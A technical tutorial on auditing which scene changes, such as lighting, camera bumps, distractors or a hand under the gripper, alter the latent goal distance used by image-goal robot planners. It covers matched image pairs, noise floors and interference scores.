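# How to test which scene changes move the distance to a goal image

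## How a goal image becomes a distance, and what there is to check

Goal-image planning uses a picture to tell a robot or software agent what to do. The user supplies a photograph of the finished scene, and the agent looks for actions that will bring its own camera view close to that photograph. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) lists object coordinates, written language and logical conditions, such as a plate being on a table, as other ways to give instructions. Pictures are attractive because they are easy to take, and because the same trained system can pursue a new goal from a new picture without anyone having to write or learn a new reward function.

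Comparing the two photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how close they are, because large objects such as the robot's own arm dominate the difference (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*). Recent systems instead pass each picture through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a vector or a grid of vectors, called an embedding. The agent then computes one number between the two embeddings, the goal distance, and tries to make it small. Hara and Suzuki (2026) observe in *Supervise What Decides Success* that these planners rank possible actions by this number alone. If a hand under the gripper doesn't change the goal distance, the robot may carry on as though the table were clear. A dimmed lamp that does change it can alter where the arm goes. An audit tries to find out, before deployment, which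 scene changes affect the goal distance.

Our example is a robot arm bolted to a table, with one fixed camera and a goal picture of a mug standing on a tray. This setup is close to one in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), where a planner called V-JEPA 2-AC controlled arms of this kind in two laboratories from goal pictures. The planner completed 80% of the pick-and-place trials with a cup and 65% with a box. The researchers also gave it two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with the object near its destination.

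### One planning step

The arm has its current camera view and the picture of the mug on the tray. One planning step works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current view into an embedding $z_0$ and the goal picture into an embedding $z_g$.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution. For this arm, one action is a small change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.
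3. A world model, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and an action, runs each candidate forward. After $H$ actions it has produced a predicted embedding $\hat z_H$. It does not need to draw a picture of the future.
4. The planner computes the goal distance between $\hat z_H$ and $z_g$ for every candidate and sorts them. The resulting order is the candidate ranking.
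5. The planner keeps the few best candidates, moves the distribution to their average and spread, and draws a fresh batch. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new photograph, and starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure that needs only a score for each candidate. Its settings vary a good deal between planners. The planner in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) draws 300 candidates per round, keeps the best 30, and runs for 10 or 30 rounds depending on the task. It executes its whole plan before observing the scene again. V-JEPA 2-AC drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, planned only one action ahead, and took 16 seconds to choose each action. The search is not guaranteed to find the best sequence. It is also random, so two runs on an identical scene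 can end in slightly different actions. Anyone comparing choices before and after a scene change has to allow for that variation.

### The formulas

LeWorldModel uses the squared Euclidean distance:

$$C(\hat z_H) = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|_2^2 = \sum_j (\hat z_{H,j} - z_{g,j})^2$$

The sum runs over every number in the embedding. V-JEPA 2-AC uses the L1 distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squares:

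$$C(\hat z_H) = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|_1 = \sum_j |\hat z_{H,j} - z_{g,j}|$$

In DINO-WM, the planner that Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built on a ready-made image encoder called DINOv2, the cost is again a squared difference, but the embedding is a grid. The encoder cuts the image into 14 × 14 patches and returns 384 numbers for each. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, write out the patch-by-patch version for a similar planner:

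$$C(\hat z_H) = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\hat z_{H,i} - z_{g,i}\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat z_{H,i}$ and $z_{g,i}$ are the predicted and goal vectors for patch $i$, $N$ is the number of patches (256 in their case), and $D$ is the number of entries in each vector (1280). Dividing by $ND$ rescales every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Squaring the differences, rather than taking their absolute values, affects how much each scene change moves the distance. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving the mug changes 6 of the 256 patches and shifts every number in them by 1, while dimming the lamp shifts every number in all 256 patches by 0.15. Averaged over the grid, the squared cost is about 0.023 for both changes. The L1 cost, which uses absolute differences, is 0.023 for the mug and 0.15 for the lamp, more than six times as much. Compared with L1, squaring gives more weight to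 strong, local changes and less to faint ones spread over the whole picture. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared the two costs across simulated and real-robot tasks and found that the squared (Euclidean) cost planned better throughout. They did not test the effect of dimming a lamp, so the example above is only a reason to audit the exact formula that the planner uses.

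Their general formula also allows a second term, a weighted distance between embeddings of the arm's position readings. If a planner includes this term, part of the score comes from joint sensors, and changes in the image affect that part only indirectly.

### One vector or a grid of them

LeWorldModel represents the entire image with one pooled vector of 192 numbers. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC keep one vector per patch. For V-JEPA 2-AC, this gives a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers in all.

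With a grid, an auditor can see roughly where in the image the distance comes from by reading each patch's share of the sum. The comparison also depends on position, because each patch of the prediction is compared only with the patch in the same place in the goal. A mug one mug's width out of place therefore differs from the goal image in two spots, where it should be and where it is, and so does a mug three widths out of place. A small camera movement misaligns the whole image. These patterns are less clear-cut with real patch vectors, since each also contains information from the rest of the image.

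A pooled vector has no such map, and pooling can lose detail. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINOv2's patch grid with its pooled summary vector, success at pushing a T-shaped block into position fell from 90% to 44%, though success in a simple maze fell only from 98% to 96%. Pooled embeddings are not always worse, however. Maes and colleagues train their encoder on recordings from the task itself, and their pooled planner beat DINO-WM on the same block-pushing task with the same computing budget.

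Neither design makes the goal distance a good measure of progress everywhere. You et al. placed a simulated agent at every reachable position in a two-room floor plan, encoded each view with LeWorldModel's encoder, and compared the goal distance with the length of the walk to the goal. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the two measures ranked positions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Over the whole floor plan, the correlation for the same goal was −0.17. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found much the same with two patch-based encoders. A ball just across a wall from the goal looks nearly right, so its goal distance is small even if the route around the wall is long. Their planner solved 21 of 25 trials that began in the goal's room and 6 of 25 that began in the other room. An audit that tries scene changes only when the task is almost done therefore tests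 the distance where it is most reliable, so the same changes also need testing from the robot's starting position.

### Which changes ought to count

A required change is one that the goal distance ought to register, because it matters to the task or to people. A nuisance change is one that it ought to ignore. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, offer a usable test, written for robots that imitate demonstrations but just as good here. A change to the image preserves the task if an expert would take the same action before and after it:

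$$a^*(s^c) = a^*(s^n)$$

where $s^c$ is the clean observation, $s^n$ the altered one and $a^*$ the expert's action. Applied to the mug and the tray, the test sorts some changes at once and leaves others open.

| Change | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The mug stands beside the tray | Required | The job is unfinished |
| Someone dims the lamp | Nuisance | The same movement is still right |
| A pen lies at the far edge of the table | Nuisance | It is in nobody's way |
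| The pen lies on the tray where the mug should go | Required | The arm must move it or place the mug elsewhere |
| A person's hand rests under the gripper | Required | The arm must stop |
| Someone bumps the camera | Nuisance for the goal | The mug belongs in the same place, though every patch has shifted |
| The mug's handle points the other way | Depends on the task | Irrelevant on a tray, important if the mug must hang on a hook |
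| The mug's shadow has moved | Depends on the task | Either the lamp has moved or the mug is in the air |

Whether the shadow matters depends on the task. From a single camera, a mug held slightly above the tray can look almost the same as one standing slightly further back, and the gap between the mug and its shadow may be the only cue that tells them apart. For a robot that sorts mugs by colour on a flat belt, the same shadow is irrelevant. D'urso and colleagues say more generally that shadows and surface textures can be irrelevant in one state and crucial in another. No single list of nuisances therefore works for all robots, and an encoder built to ignore shadows will ignore them in every task it is used for.

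The test also depends on what an imagined expert would do. It counts the hand under the gripper as a required change only because a sensible expert would stop. If every demonstration was recorded at an empty table, the recordings don't show whether an expert would stop for a hand, so somebody has to decide that in advance.

### Two ways to be wrong

The distance to the goal image can change with things that don't matter to the task, such as lighting. Suppose the goal image shows the tray in bright light, but the lamp is now dim. Some candidate plans may score better because they leave the arm in a position where the resulting image happens to look brighter. Changes in appearance can seriously harm these planners' performance. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports tests in which block-pushing success collapsed when the background turned red, blue or purple.

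The distance can also make the opposite error and ignore something the task requires. Hara and Suzuki measured how precisely an embedding records the position of the robot's hand. In their cube-stacking task, a trial succeeded only if the hand ended within 2 cm of its goal position. When they used linear regression to read the hand position from LeWorldModel's embedding, the median error was 3.2 cm. For three ready-made encoders, it ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 cm. These errors show that the embeddings record position coarsely, but they don't prove that the goal distance misses any particular placement, because the distance isn't computed from a linear readout. Terver and colleagues saw what looks like the practical result in a simulated reaching task, where an arm planning from images alone got near its goal and then oscillated. They attributed this to small movements near the goal hardly changing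 the distance. The distance can also be a poor guide when the embedding does contain the needed information, as in a two-room navigation test in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026), where planning on the raw distance succeeded in 1.7% of cases.

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Training an encoder to ignore lighting makes the distance less sensitive to lamps, but it may also remove the shadow that showed the mug was still in the air. A single robustness score can hide this loss, since an encoder that returned the same vector for every image would score perfectly without being able to detect whether the mug had moved.

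### Why the picture does not settle it

When a user photographs a mug on a tray as a goal, the photograph shows only one of the outcomes they would accept. Batra and colleagues write the set of acceptable outcomes as $S^*$ and note that it usually has many members: the mug a little to the left, the handle turned, the curtains open. A goal distance computed from the photograph is smallest for scenes that match it in the features the encoder registers, so it ranks acceptable outcomes against each other even though the user would be happy with any of them. *RoboCat* (2023), a paper on a robot that takes goal images, lists lighting and the positions of distractors (objects irrelevant to the task) among the unrelated information in such images. In *RT-Sketch* (2024), Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues call goal images over-specified and try hand-drawn sketches instead, which leave out the clutter.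 With distractors on the table, human raters scored the sketch-guided robot about one and a half times as high as the image-guided one for how well the result matched the goal.

Goal images also leave things out. Batra and colleagues mention objects hidden from view and objects meant to go inside other objects. If the user wanted a spoon in the mug and the camera cannot see into it, the goal image does not show whether the spoon is there.

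The planning step corrects none of this. The plain formulas give every number in the embedding the same weight, so a feature's effect on the distance depends on how much it changes those numbers, which depends on how the encoder was trained. Terver and colleagues compared ready-made encoders of the same size. Planning worked better with image encoders of the DINO family than with V-JEPA video encoders, and the newest DINO version had a clear advantage only in photorealistic scenes. They attribute the first result to DINO's sharper separation of objects, which is plausible but hard to confirm from success rates. Results for one encoder are therefore weak evidence about another, even when the planner, the robot and the goal image stay the same.

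### Three questions, in order

To check whether a change moves the embedding, the auditor encodes a matched pair, two images of one scene that differ in a single named factor, and subtracts one embedding from the other to get the displacement, $d$. If $d$ is zero, the planner can't detect the change in that scene and will choose the same action, given the same arm readings and random draws. This is the ideal result for a dimmed lamp but the worst possible one for a hand under the gripper, and no adjustment to the distance formula can make the planner detect the hand.

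*Does it move the goal distance?* An embedding can move a long way without this happening. For the squared Euclidean cost,

$$\|z + d - z_g\|^2 - \|z - z_g\|^2 = 2\,d\cdot(z - z_g) + \|d\|^2$$

The last term is never negative. The term before it is negative whenever the displacement points partly towards the goal embedding, so the two can cancel. The negative term can also outweigh the last one, in which case a required change, such as a mug tipped on its side, brings the scene closer to the goal by the planner's measure. The sign of the result therefore matters as well as its size.

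A scene change can move the distance to the goal image without changing the action the planner chooses. If a lamp adds the same amount to every candidate's distance, the ranking stays the same, and so does the action. The action can also change when the distance for the current scene does not, because the distances for the predicted outcomes may shift enough to reorder them. The auditor therefore has to run the planner even when the current distance hasn't moved. Encoding an image takes a fraction of a second, but V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan each action. Every matched pair needs two runs, and because the search is random, each pair has to be repeated, which soon limits how many changes anyone can try.

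## Controlled perturbation tests: building matched pairs and measuring the movement

Planning is slow, so it makes sense to test hundreds of scene changes on the encoder alone and run the planner only on a shorter list. The hard part is making two pictures that differ in only one thing and deciding how big a difference has to be to matter.

### Writing the list first

The test starts with a list of things that could change in front of the camera. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes five kinds of variation for testing robots: object positions, number of objects, surface textures, lighting and camera position. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve more concrete changes for an arm that grasps objects on a table: red, green and blue lighting, a red, green and blue tabletop, four added objects such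 as a trash can and a laptop, a person standing close by, and a table of a different height. Both lists consist mostly of nuisance changes, so the auditor has to add the required ones for the mug robot: the mug beside the tray, the mug on its side, and a hand under the gripper.

Each entry also needs a size, since "a dimmer lamp" doesn't specify how much dimmer. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, put different kinds of change on a common scale by dividing each change by a fixed unit for its kind. The unit is 3.48° for swinging the camera sideways and a quarter of a photographic stop for brightness. They test at 2, 4 and 8 units. Eight units of brightness is two stops, or a factor of four in the amount of light. The choice of units is partly a judgement, so eight units of camera movement and eight units of brightness are not necessarily equally severe, but another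 auditor can repeat the test.

Before encoding anything, the auditor writes next to each factor whether the goal distance should rise, fall or stay the same, and by roughly how much. People can find a reason for almost any number once they have seen it, and intuition is a poor guide to which changes matter. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the success rate of Majumdar and colleagues' robot arm from about 65% to about 10%, even though the arm had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied positions. A person standing near the table made almost no difference. That arm imitated demonstrations and had no goal distance, so the figures don't carry over to goal-image planners. But whether "almost no difference" is a good result depends on whether the robot should have reacted to the person, and someone has to decide that before the test.

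Tests on pictures can't cover changes that the pictures don't show, such as changes in mass, friction or temperature. For example, a mug full of water looks just like an empty one from the side, and two identical pictures give a displacement of zero with any encoder.

### Rendering, photographing or editing the pair

A simulator gives the most control. In *stable-worldmodel*, the auditor can change one property, such as the background colour or the size of the agent, and keep everything else fixed. *SceneForge* (2026) changes the 3D scene before rendering the pictures, so several cameras show the same altered scene, which is useful for robot arms with a second camera on the wrist.

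Changing one setting in a simulator can change several things in the picture. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. They wanted to vary whether the ball had support, but the two versions also differed in shadows and in which surfaces were hidden behind others. Some of these differences are unavoidable, because a hole looks different from a platform. For each factor, the auditor has to decide whether a change in shadow is part of that factor. Moving the lamp should also move the shadow, but if only the mug's colour changes, a shifted shadow is a mistake in the pair.

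A bigger worry is that the encoder may treat rendered pictures differently from camera pictures. *ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated scene from a single photograph of a real workspace, which is about as close as an auditor can get without modelling the room by hand. The peak signal-to-noise ratio between render and photograph averaged 13.25 decibels over ten scenes, which means a typical pixel error of roughly a fifth of the full brightness range. The geometry was much more accurate than the appearance. In five scenes with stable reconstructions, robot movements recorded in the real room still grasped and moved the right object in the simulated one. But appearance affects an encoder's output, so it makes sense to treat the photograph and its render as a separate pair and measure the displacement between them. If that displacement is much larger than all the others,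 results from rendered pairs are provisional.

Photographing the real table avoids this gap. *ObjectDrop* (2024), a method for removing objects from pictures, needed pairs of training photos that differed in one object. Professional photographers put the camera on a tripod, took a picture, removed the object without disturbing anything else, and took another. *VIBE* (2026) got similar pairs from crowdworkers, who had to lock the camera in place between the before and after shots. The mug robot's camera is already bolted down, so the auditor can use it to follow the same steps.

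Automatic exposure can alter more of a photograph than the intended change. If someone swaps a white mug for a black one, the camera may brighten the whole picture to compensate, which changes every patch. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on embeddings could identify camera settings and image processing well above chance. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing could be identified more than 80% of the time from the embeddings of some encoders trained on captioned pictures. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels, generally carried the weakest traces. Stojnić and colleagues list DINOv2, the self-supervised encoder inside DINO-WM, among the least sensitive. It may still respond to these changes, so the auditor should lock the exposure,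 white balance and focus, and save every picture in the same format at the same quality.

If the robot's camera will run on automatic settings in daily use, the auditor should repeat the important pairs with those settings switched on. The locked pairs isolate the lamp's effect. The automatic pairs also include the camera's adjustment to the lamp, so they show the combined effect that the planner will have to handle.

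Editing a picture is the easiest way to add something that would be dangerous or awkward to stage, such as a person lying on the floor. Majumdar and colleagues used written instructions to have the image editor Imagen 3 produce four versions of each picture. A vision-language model then compared the four with the original and either picked the best or rejected them all. The researchers collected 100 edited pictures per factor, measured how far their embeddings were from those of ordinary pictures, and used the distances to predict the robot's success rate. In more than 500 real trials, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one robot policy and 19 for another. When the researchers used about 20 real photographs per factor instead, the errors were 20 and 21 points, though the smaller number of pictures may explain the larger errors. The edits were evidently good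 enough to predict broad drops in performance.

A matched pair has to meet a higher standard because the auditor wants to attribute the movement to one factor. Majumdar and colleagues found that their lighting edits left the shadows unchanged, and that edits for two cameras gave the added object different shapes. Image editors also change things the instruction didn't mention. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one that moved an elephant and one that beautified a person. *MCIE* (2026) describes an editor that altered buildings throughout a picture when the instruction was to make the weather sunny.

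Two simple checks catch many of the unintended changes. First, the auditor can subtract one picture from the other, look for differences outside the intended area, and paste the original pixels back there. The intended area has to include any shadow or reflection the new object should cast. This check doesn't work for lighting edits, which affect the whole picture. Second, the auditor can run some pictures through the editor with an instruction that should change nothing visible. Any resulting displacement comes from the editing software, and the auditor should compare it with the displacement from the real edits.

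Each method has its own faults, so it is worth making a few of the pairs by two methods. For example, the auditor could dim the real lamp and also dim the lamp in the simulator. If the two displacements differ greatly in length or direction, something other than the lamp is affecting at least one of them.

### Measuring what happens when nothing changes

Two photographs of an unchanged scene differ slightly, even from the same camera. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, without touching the phone. The pictures looked identical, but an image classifier labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". They also saved photographs at three JPEG qualities, and for 7.6% of the photographs the classifier was right at one quality and wrong at another. They used a small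 classifier for phones, and a current encoder may well be steadier, but the auditor has to measure how steady the encoder being tested is.

The noise floor is the set of embedding displacements between repeated shots of an unchanged scene, and measuring it takes about twenty shots. If changing a lamp or a pen shifts the embedding no further than the repeats do, there is no evidence that the change had any effect. It is best to alternate unchanged and changed shots, because if all the unchanged shots were taken in the morning and all the changed ones in the afternoon, the difference in sunlight would look like an effect of the pen.

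Noise also makes displacements look longer than they are. Suppose each shot adds an independent random error to the embedding, $e_1$ in one picture and $e_2$ in the other, each with an average squared length of $\sigma^2$. The auditor measures $d + e_2 - e_1$ instead of the true displacement $d$, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d + e_2 - e_1\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + 2\sigma^2$$

Noise gives the measured displacement a nonzero length even when $d$ is zero. Two repeats of an unchanged scene have an average squared displacement of exactly $2\sigma^2$, so the auditor can subtract $2\sigma^2$ from the average squared displacement of the changed pairs. The change in squared goal distance has no such bias, because noise adds $\sigma^2$ on average to the squared distance both before and after, and these contributions cancel. The change still varies from shot to shot, so a steady average requires several shots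 of each version.

A simulator may return exactly the same picture every time, which gives a noise floor of zero. That is far too low for real images, so the auditor should judge rendered pairs against repeat shots from the real camera.

### Why a moved embedding may leave the distance alone

Multiplying out the new squared distance, $\|(z - z_g) + d\|^2$, and subtracting the old one leaves the change in the planner's score:

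$$\Delta C = \|d\|^2 + 2\,d\cdot(z - z_g)$$

The second term depends on the direction of the movement and can cancel or outweigh the first. Suppose the scene is 10 units from the goal and the embedding moves by 2.

| Direction of the displacement | $\|d\|^2$ | $2\,d\cdot(z-z_g)$ | New squared distance | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | 4 | −40 | 64 | 8 |
| At right angles to it | 4 | 0 | 104 | about 10.2 |
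| Straight away from the goal | 4 | +40 | 144 | 12 |

The same amount of movement can bring the scene a fifth closer to the goal, move it a fifth further away, or barely change the distance, depending on its direction. If a 2-unit displacement has a component of 0.2 units towards the goal, the distance stays at exactly 10.

The goal distance can't change by more than the length of the embedding's displacement, which is why the table runs only from 8 to 12. The same limit holds for the L1 cost if the auditor also measures the displacement in L1. A very short displacement therefore shows that a lamp or a pen has little effect on that scene's current goal distance, but a long one shows only that the distance might have changed. The formula above applies only to the squared Euclidean cost, so for a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC the auditor should compute both distances with the planner's own formula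 and subtract.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any other. LeWorldModel's embeddings have 192 dimensions, so a random displacement of length 2 would change a distance of 10 to somewhere between about 10.05 and 10.34 roughly two times in three. But changing the lighting doesn't move embeddings in random directions. In the deeper layers of two video encoders, Hristov and colleagues found that changes in hue, brightness and object colour moved different scenes in partly similar directions. If a user took the goal picture in bright light, turning up the lamp might bring every scene closer to the goal, wherever the mug is.

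The effect of a change also depends on which picture contains it. If the lamp is equally dim in the goal picture and the current view, and this displaces both embeddings by the same $d$, the distance stays the same because $(z + d) - (z_g + d) = z - z_g$. The auditor should therefore try each change in the current view alone, in the goal picture alone and in both. A distance that holds steady only when both pictures contain the change suggests taking a new goal picture whenever the lighting changes, as a simple precaution.

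### Choosing a yardstick

The raw length of an embedding shift means little on its own. In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's own movement in a simulated grid world shifted the embedding. The average squared displacement was about 165 in one encoder and 0.06 in another. The first encoder's embeddings may have larger values overall, so this gap doesn't show that it is nearly 2,800 times as sensitive.

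Hristov and colleagues deal with this by dividing each displacement by the median distance between unrelated videos. A change of hue moved V-JEPA 2's embedding by about 57% of that median in the first layer and about 8% in the last. This is a fair way to compare layers or encoders, but it is less helpful for judging a planner, which compares pictures of the same table with the mug a few centimetres further left. A shift of 8% of the median distance could easily exceed the difference between a finished job and an unfinished one.

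For the mug robot, a more useful yardstick is the drop in goal distance when the task moves one real step forward, say when the mug is 2 cm closer to its place on the tray:

$$R = \frac{\Delta C_{\text{factor}}}{|\Delta C_{\text{step}}|}$$

If dimming the lamp gives $R = 2$, it worsens the planner's score as much as moving the mug two steps backwards would.

The step should be a distance on the table, not one frame of video. *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that the differences between features from consecutive frames were often close to zero, and dividing by such a small number makes any nuisance look large. Averaging the numerator and denominator separately over many scenes before dividing is also safer, because it keeps one tiny denominator from dominating the result. As the two-room tests showed, the step may not lower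 the goal distance everywhere. If moving the mug forward raises the distance at some points on the route, the auditor should report that instead of a ratio, because the planner then has a problem even without a nuisance change such as moving a lamp.

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel by changing an object's colour partway through a recording, or making the object jump to a random place, and found that the jump raised the model's prediction error. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeats the comparison on 100 matched events per task and divides the response to the jump by the response to the new colour. For LeWorldModel, the ratio was 2.5 in block-pushing, 1.9 with a cube and 1.3 in two-room navigation, where the new colour caused about three quarters as much error as the jump. A model trained to compare the outcomes of different actions from the same state had a ratio of 7.5 in the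 same task. These ratios use prediction errors, but the same calculation works for goal distances.

### The mug robot, with invented numbers

The table below applies this method to the running example, using invented numbers. The mug stands beside the tray, 10 units from the goal, so the squared distance is 100. Moving the mug 2 cm nearer lowers the squared distance by 4, which counts as one step. Before measuring, the auditor decided that a nuisance change may move the squared distance by at most a quarter of a step in either direction, and that a required change that makes things worse must raise it by at least one step.

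| Change | Expected | Length of $d$ | Part of $d$ pointing away from the goal | Change in squared distance | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeat shots) | No change | up to 0.3 | about 0 | within ±0.5 | within ±0.13 |
| Mug 2 cm nearer | Fall | 1.0 | −0.25 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| Pen at the far edge | No change | 0.6 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Lamp dimmed | No change | 2.0 | +0.20 | +8.0 | +2.0 |
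| Camera bumped | No change | 3.0 | +0.75 | +24.0 | +6.0 |
| Mug on its side | Rise | 1.5 | −0.15 | −0.75 | −0.2 |
| Hand under the gripper | Rise | 1.2 | −0.07 | about 0 | 0 |

The pen passes. The lamp and the camera fail because they change the distance too much, and a small bump to the camera outweighs 12 cm of real progress. The tipped mug fails because it moves the embedding further than a real step does, but slightly towards the goal, so the planner's score improves when the mug falls over.

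The hand result is the most worrying because the goal distance doesn't change at all, even though the embedding moves by four times the noise floor and farther than it does in a real step. A test that measured only embedding displacement would have passed it. Because the hand does alter the embedding, a different cost or a separate detector working from the same embedding might still pick it up.

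### Averages, worst cases and combinations

Each row of the table covers one change but in practice would summarise many scenes, and opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If dimming the lamp raises the squared distance by 8 in half the scenes and lowers it by 8 in the rest, the average change is zero. Hristov and colleagues found a real case with their falling ball. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. The impossible event therefore had the higher error over the opening and the lower error on the solid platform, a reversal that averaging the two settings would have hidden.

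Alongside the average, the auditor should report the typical size of the change regardless of sign, and the worst scene. The auditor should also inspect the worst pair by eye, because it is often flawed by a stray edit or a nudged camera. If the pair is sound, it may be the most important result of the audit.

Changes can also combine. Suppose the lamp displaces the embedding by $d_1$ and the camera by $d_2$, and that with both changes the embedding moves by exactly $d_1 + d_2$. The squared distance still doesn't add up neatly:

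$$\Delta C_{12} = \Delta C_1 + \Delta C_2 + 2\,d_1\cdot d_2$$

With the lengths in the table, 2 for the lamp and 3 for the camera, the last term could be anything from −12 to +12, or three steps in either direction. The displacements also may not add in a real encoder. To check, the auditor needs four pictures: one with neither change, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. If $z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}$ is no larger than noise would produce, the displacements add.

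Sawada and Kasahara show how much testing one change at a time can miss. They tested six robot policies that follow written instructions on 400 fixed starting configurations, applying six disturbances to each configuration separately and then all together at the same settings. Some configurations passed under every disturbance alone but failed under the combination, while others failed under at least one alone but passed under the combination. These two groups can nearly cancel in the overall success rate. In one case where they did, they made up 29% of the configurations. For one policy at the mildest level, three quarters of the failures under combined disturbances came from configurations that had passed under each disturbance alone. None of these policies plans with a goal distance, so the percentages don't carry over to planners that do, but the cancelling would be just as easy to miss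 in an average over distances.

There are usually too many combinations of scene changes to test them all. Eight factors with two settings each give 28 pairs of factors and 256 combinations. It seems sensible to start with changes that tend to occur together. In the evening, for example, a different lamp is on and the shadows change, while a person reaching across the table adds a hand and a sleeve to the scene and may bump the camera.

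### A crossed design: FactorWorld

Shi and colleagues built a larger version of the same idea for a system called FactorWorld. In each simulated scene, they took four paths for the agent and four for the objects around it, and rendered all sixteen combinations, matched moment by moment. The surrounding object is a wandering blue ball in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and the other traffic in the driving simulators MetaDrive and CARLA. Because every agent path appears with every path of the surrounding objects, one can keep the agent's path fixed and measure how the embedding changes with the surrounding objects' path, or the reverse.

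Their basic interference ratio comes from a simpler set of pictures in which each kind of motion is either on or off. Let $z_{00}$ be the embedding with nothing moving, $z_{10}$ with only the agent moving and $z_{01}$ with only the outside objects moving. Then

$$E_A = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_{10} - z_{00}\|^2, \qquad E_B = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_{01} - z_{00}\|^2$$

and the ratio is $E_B / E_A$. It would be zero if outside motion left the embedding untouched. Since both quantities are squared lengths, the square root of the ratio compares the movements themselves.

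| Simulator | $E_A$ (agent) | $E_B$ (outside objects) | $E_B/E_A$ | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 164.8 | 62.2 | 0.377 | 0.61 |
| MetaDrive | 372.5 | 183.5 | 0.493 | 0.70 |
| CARLA | 371.8 | 34.3 | 0.092 | 0.30 |

Shi and colleagues list these figures for LeWorldModel. In MiniGrid, the wandering ball moved the embedding about 61% as far as the agent's own movement did. In MetaDrive, they used the same trained network for the LeWorldModel results and for those of a related encoder, JEPA, so 0.493 is not a separate measurement of LeWorldModel. A high ratio is not always a fault, because a car that might block the road should move the embedding. The auditor therefore has to compare the ratio with the expected responses they wrote down at the start.

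The sixteen combinations provide two more scores. The average score, called NOR, takes the mean distance between embeddings that share an agent path but differ in the outside path, and divides it by the mean distance when the outside path stays the same and the agent's differs. The worst-partner score, Group-IRS, looks at the most disruptive outside path instead of the average one:

$$\text{Group-IRS} = \mathbb{E}_g\left[1 - \frac{\frac{1}{A}\sum_a \max_b \|z_{a,b} - \mu_a\|}{\max_{a,b}\|z_{a,b} - \mu\|}\right]$$

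Here $a$ is the agent's path, $b$ is the outside path and $A$ is the number of agent paths. $\mu_a$ is the average embedding for agent path $a$, $\mu$ is the average of all sixteen, and $g$ runs over scenes and moments. A score of 1 means that no outside path moved the embedding. Both scores can also be computed with the roles swapped, treating the outside objects as what to track and the agent as the interference.

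NOR and the worst-partner score can point to different conclusions. Shi and colleagues trained an extra network to separate the agent from its surroundings. In MetaDrive, for the part of LeWorldModel's embedding that should follow the traffic, NOR dropped from 30.6 to 10.7, a large apparent improvement. But the worst-partner score rose only from 0.185 to 0.196, meaning the agent's most disruptive path still disturbed that part of the embedding almost as badly as before.

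Scores also depend heavily on which images are compared. For the agent's side in MetaDrive, NOR was 0.03 before the extra training, while the on-off comparison gives 0.70 as a length. Swapping one traffic route for another is a different change from setting parked traffic in motion, and the two results may not come from the same trained network. Both figures may be correct, but anyone who quotes one should say which comparison it came from.

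A falling ratio can also hide rising interference. In MiniGrid, Shi and colleagues trained JEPA's agent-tracking part further, and its ratio fell from 0.3844 to 0.3820. The effect of the outside objects rose from 0.0135 to 0.0140, but the agent's effect grew slightly faster. The difference is tiny here but could be larger in other cases, which is a good reason to report $E_A$ and $E_B$ next to every ratio, as they do.

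For the mug robot, the auditor could pair each of four arm movements with each of four positions of a bystander's hand, then compute the same scores from changes in the goal distance instead of the embedding. These sixteen pictures per scene would show whether the hand's effect depends on where the arm is. Low interference wouldn't guarantee good plans, though, as Shi and colleagues' test of candidate rankings showed.

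### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the auditor tests 60 pairs with a hand under the gripper, and the goal distance rises as it should in every one. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ pairs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

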